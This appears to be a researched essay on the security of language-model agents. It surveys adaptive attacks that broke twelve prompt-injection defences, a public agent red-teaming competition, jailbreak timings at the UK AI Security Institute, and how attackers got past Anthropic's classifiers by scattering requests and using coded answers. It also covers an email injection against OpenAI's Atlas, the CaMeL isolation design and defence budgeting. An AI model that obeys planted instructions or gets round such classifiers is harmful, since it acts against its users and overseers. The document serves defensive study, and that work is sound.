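| Add a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
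| Add a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the model a second time with a hidden test task | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

With a standard list of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also compared automated search with human attackers in a selection of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

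The researchers tested different defences on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They aimed to find out whether each defence could fail, so the percentages also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and his co-authors still consider detectors useful for stopping some unsophisticated attackers.

### A public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models working as agents in 44 simulated settings, where the agents had tools to use and rules to follow. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these got an agent to break its rules. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model on every type of violation the organisers had chosen.

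Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. The rate was 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when the attacker planted instructions in material the agent would read. For prohibited actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for planted instructions. Even the low rates offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If each session independently has a 5.7% chance of success, an attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 sessions.

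The organisers then collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they produced nearly all the violations on most models. The organisers had selected these attacks because they worked, so the results apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks.

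The prize money was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. Some participants presumably also competed for fun or reputation, so a criminal might have to pay more. But the price would have to be much higher to deter anyone with a valuable target.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for most prohibited requests of a certain kind. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team, which plays the attacker, reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart (Davies, 2025). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at 40-fold.

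Results varied widely around the average. On one model, Davies and his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gains to effort and investment. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models were not reliably safer. His team broke every system it tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

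Some of the improvement comes from classifiers that monitor the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first version, which checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had one classifier check the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they later put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations.

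Paid attackers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five harmful answers, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
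| Prompt and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Checked together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems had been equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the second would occur about a quarter of the time. The working hours also suggest that the second system was harder to break. Four attacks on the first system answered all eight questions at that level of detail and took 27 hours on average, while the only such attack on the second took 100 hours.

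The final version also uses signals from inside the language model. In the developer's own tests, it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system, and nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight questions in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

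A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presented an automated attack that defeats such classifiers using only information about whether each attempt was blocked. Earlier jailbreaks often made the model perform worse. In tests by Cunningham and his co-authors, two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the new attack got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifier on three later Claude models, which lost less than 5% of their performance.

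### Two official views of prompt injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both warned that prompt injection may never go away. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, gives its reasons in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command, a visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

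A language model does not separate instructions from data. If a recruiter asks it to assess a CV, the request and the CV become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. A candidate can hide a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve him. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore such sentences, but the model still processes the request and the CV in the same way. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

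OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams, which also keep adapting. Atlas is a browser in which an agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent. In one test, this attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to his chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks, but did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after that training.

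Neither statement relies on Gödel. David C's reason is a fact about how current models process text, and it would no longer apply to a model that kept instructions separate from data. OpenAI's statement is a forecast based on experience with scams. David C also says there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack, much as NIST argues, but he uses this only against filters that look for known phrases, where it is correct.

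### Keeping instructions and data apart

Developers can also separate instructions from data outside the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to do this in 2025. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. A second model reads the emails and web pages but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this software labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

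Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of the next board meeting in her inbox and enter it in her calendar. The first model writes a program that searches the inbox, has the second model extract the date, and creates the calendar entry. An attacker has sent her an email with instructions to forward her tax documents. The email may completely mislead the second model, but that model can only return a date, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

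If the software and the policy are correct, no text in an email can add a step or send data to a forbidden recipient. This holds however an attack is phrased, because the guarantee doesn't depend on recognising attacks. The seL4 kernel protects files in a similar way.

Under CaMeL, an attacker can still make the second model return the wrong date, or a false summary if the user has asked for one. A policy that allows too much will let data out. CaMeL also does not prevent jailbreaks, because it trusts the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the tool programs are written in a restricted form of Python, with features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. It recommends a simpler language with a fixed limit on every loop.

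The separation makes the agent less useful for some tasks. A user cannot tell it to do whatever her manager's latest email asks, because the first model has to write the program without reading that email. Somebody also has to write policies for the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, CaMeL is much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or limiting the available tools, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". How much usefulness a company loses depends on how often its agents need to take instructions from what they read.

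### Breaches and failed attacks

A long run of breaches does not prove that defence is impossible. Attackers exploited SQL injection for more than a decade, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010. Yet a reliable fix existed, and such attacks are now rare.

The twelve defences that Nasr and his co-authors broke all depend on a neural network to resist or recognise hostile text. Their failure is good evidence that the next defence of that type will fail too, especially if its designers have tested it only on old attacks. It is much weaker evidence against CaMeL, which was not among the twelve, or against the museum chatbot.

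The opposite mistake is to treat a defence as secure because nobody has broken it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system in 1,700 hours of testing. But if testers found one every 570 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in that time. This estimate also assumes that real attackers have the same skills and tools as the testers, and the footnote about outside experts gives reason to doubt that.

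Herley argues that because observation cannot show a system to be secure, a prediction that it will be breached can come true but can never be proved wrong unless it includes a date. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that somebody will guess it. Likewise, if a chatbot ran for fifty years without a breach, that would not refute NIST's statement that some prompt will always defeat an AI system, because the prompt might not have been found yet. Only a proof could support such a claim, and Vassilev's does not.

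A proof of security also starts from assumptions about what attackers can do. According to Herley, a successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will expose a wrong assumption that they can, so engineers will keep using a defence they don't need. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests treating security claims like scientific theories, which researchers revise whenever somebody finds a counterexample.

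### What "not perfect" means for a budget

A defender who gives up on perfect security can still make attacks harder to carry out, watch for them and limit the damage they do. NIST's advice covers all three. How many resources to put into each depends on numbers that cannot be derived from a theorem that a bad prompt exists.

If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find costs about $17 and one that takes seven hours costs $700. The increase would deter a fraudster who expects to make $500, but not a foreign intelligence service. The fraudster might still go ahead if he can sell the jailbreak to a hundred others, which brings the cost down to $7 each. A company therefore needs to know how quickly it can detect and block a jailbreak, as well as how long one takes to find. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence that a group of ordinary graphics processors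 can break in a day is nothing like encryption, which can take more computation to break than anyone has.

Limiting the damage an attack can do can save more money than a better filter. Suppose a company's assistant follows injected instructions in three emails a year on average, and each successful attack costs $100,000, for an expected loss of $300,000 a year. A filter that stops nine out of ten of these attacks reduces the loss to $30,000. If the company instead removes the assistant's access to bank accounts and customer files, and each successful attack then costs only $1,000, the loss falls to $3,000. But if the restricted assistant also does $50,000 less useful work a year, the filter is the better choice, at least until attackers adapt to it.

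The numbers in this example are invented, but a company has to estimate its own before choosing. Some prompt will get through in every version of the example, so knowing this does not help the company choose.

David C, crediting an online discussion, advises that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading emails from strangers could then use only the tools the company would give to a stranger. OpenAI similarly advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and to check before it sends an email or buys something.

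Monitoring also depends on how often the classifier raises an alarm. With a million conversations a day, a classifier that flags 0.05% of them produces 500 alarms, while one that flags 0.38% produces 3,800. If 20 of the million are attacks and the first classifier catches them all, 480 of its 500 alarms are still false. Counting alarms per account makes attacks easier to find. An ordinary user would set off the alarm about once every two thousand conversations, so an account with fifty alarms in a thousand conversations deserves attention. The automated attack of 2026 is refined using blocked attempts, so somebody developing it is likely to set off many alarms, though they can spread them over many accounts.

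Without such numbers, security advice tends to accumulate. Herley points out that every new attack is a reason to add a measure, but no observation is ever a reason to drop one. For example, users have long heard that they need a different strong password for every account. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, they would have to memorise 4,525 bits, including which password belongs to which account, which is equivalent to more than 1,300 digits of π.

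His remedy is to state which outcome a measure should improve and under what conditions, so that the claim can be proved wrong. Lifeboats make no difference until a ship sinks, so a shipping company cannot test them by comparing ordinary voyages. Similarly, NIST's advice to keep searching for weaknesses becomes testable if a company predicts that monthly updates will raise the time its red team needs to find a universal jailbreak from ten hours to fifty, or that they will prevent losses greater than their cost. If the time stays at ten hours and the losses don't fall, the company can spend the money on restricting access instead.
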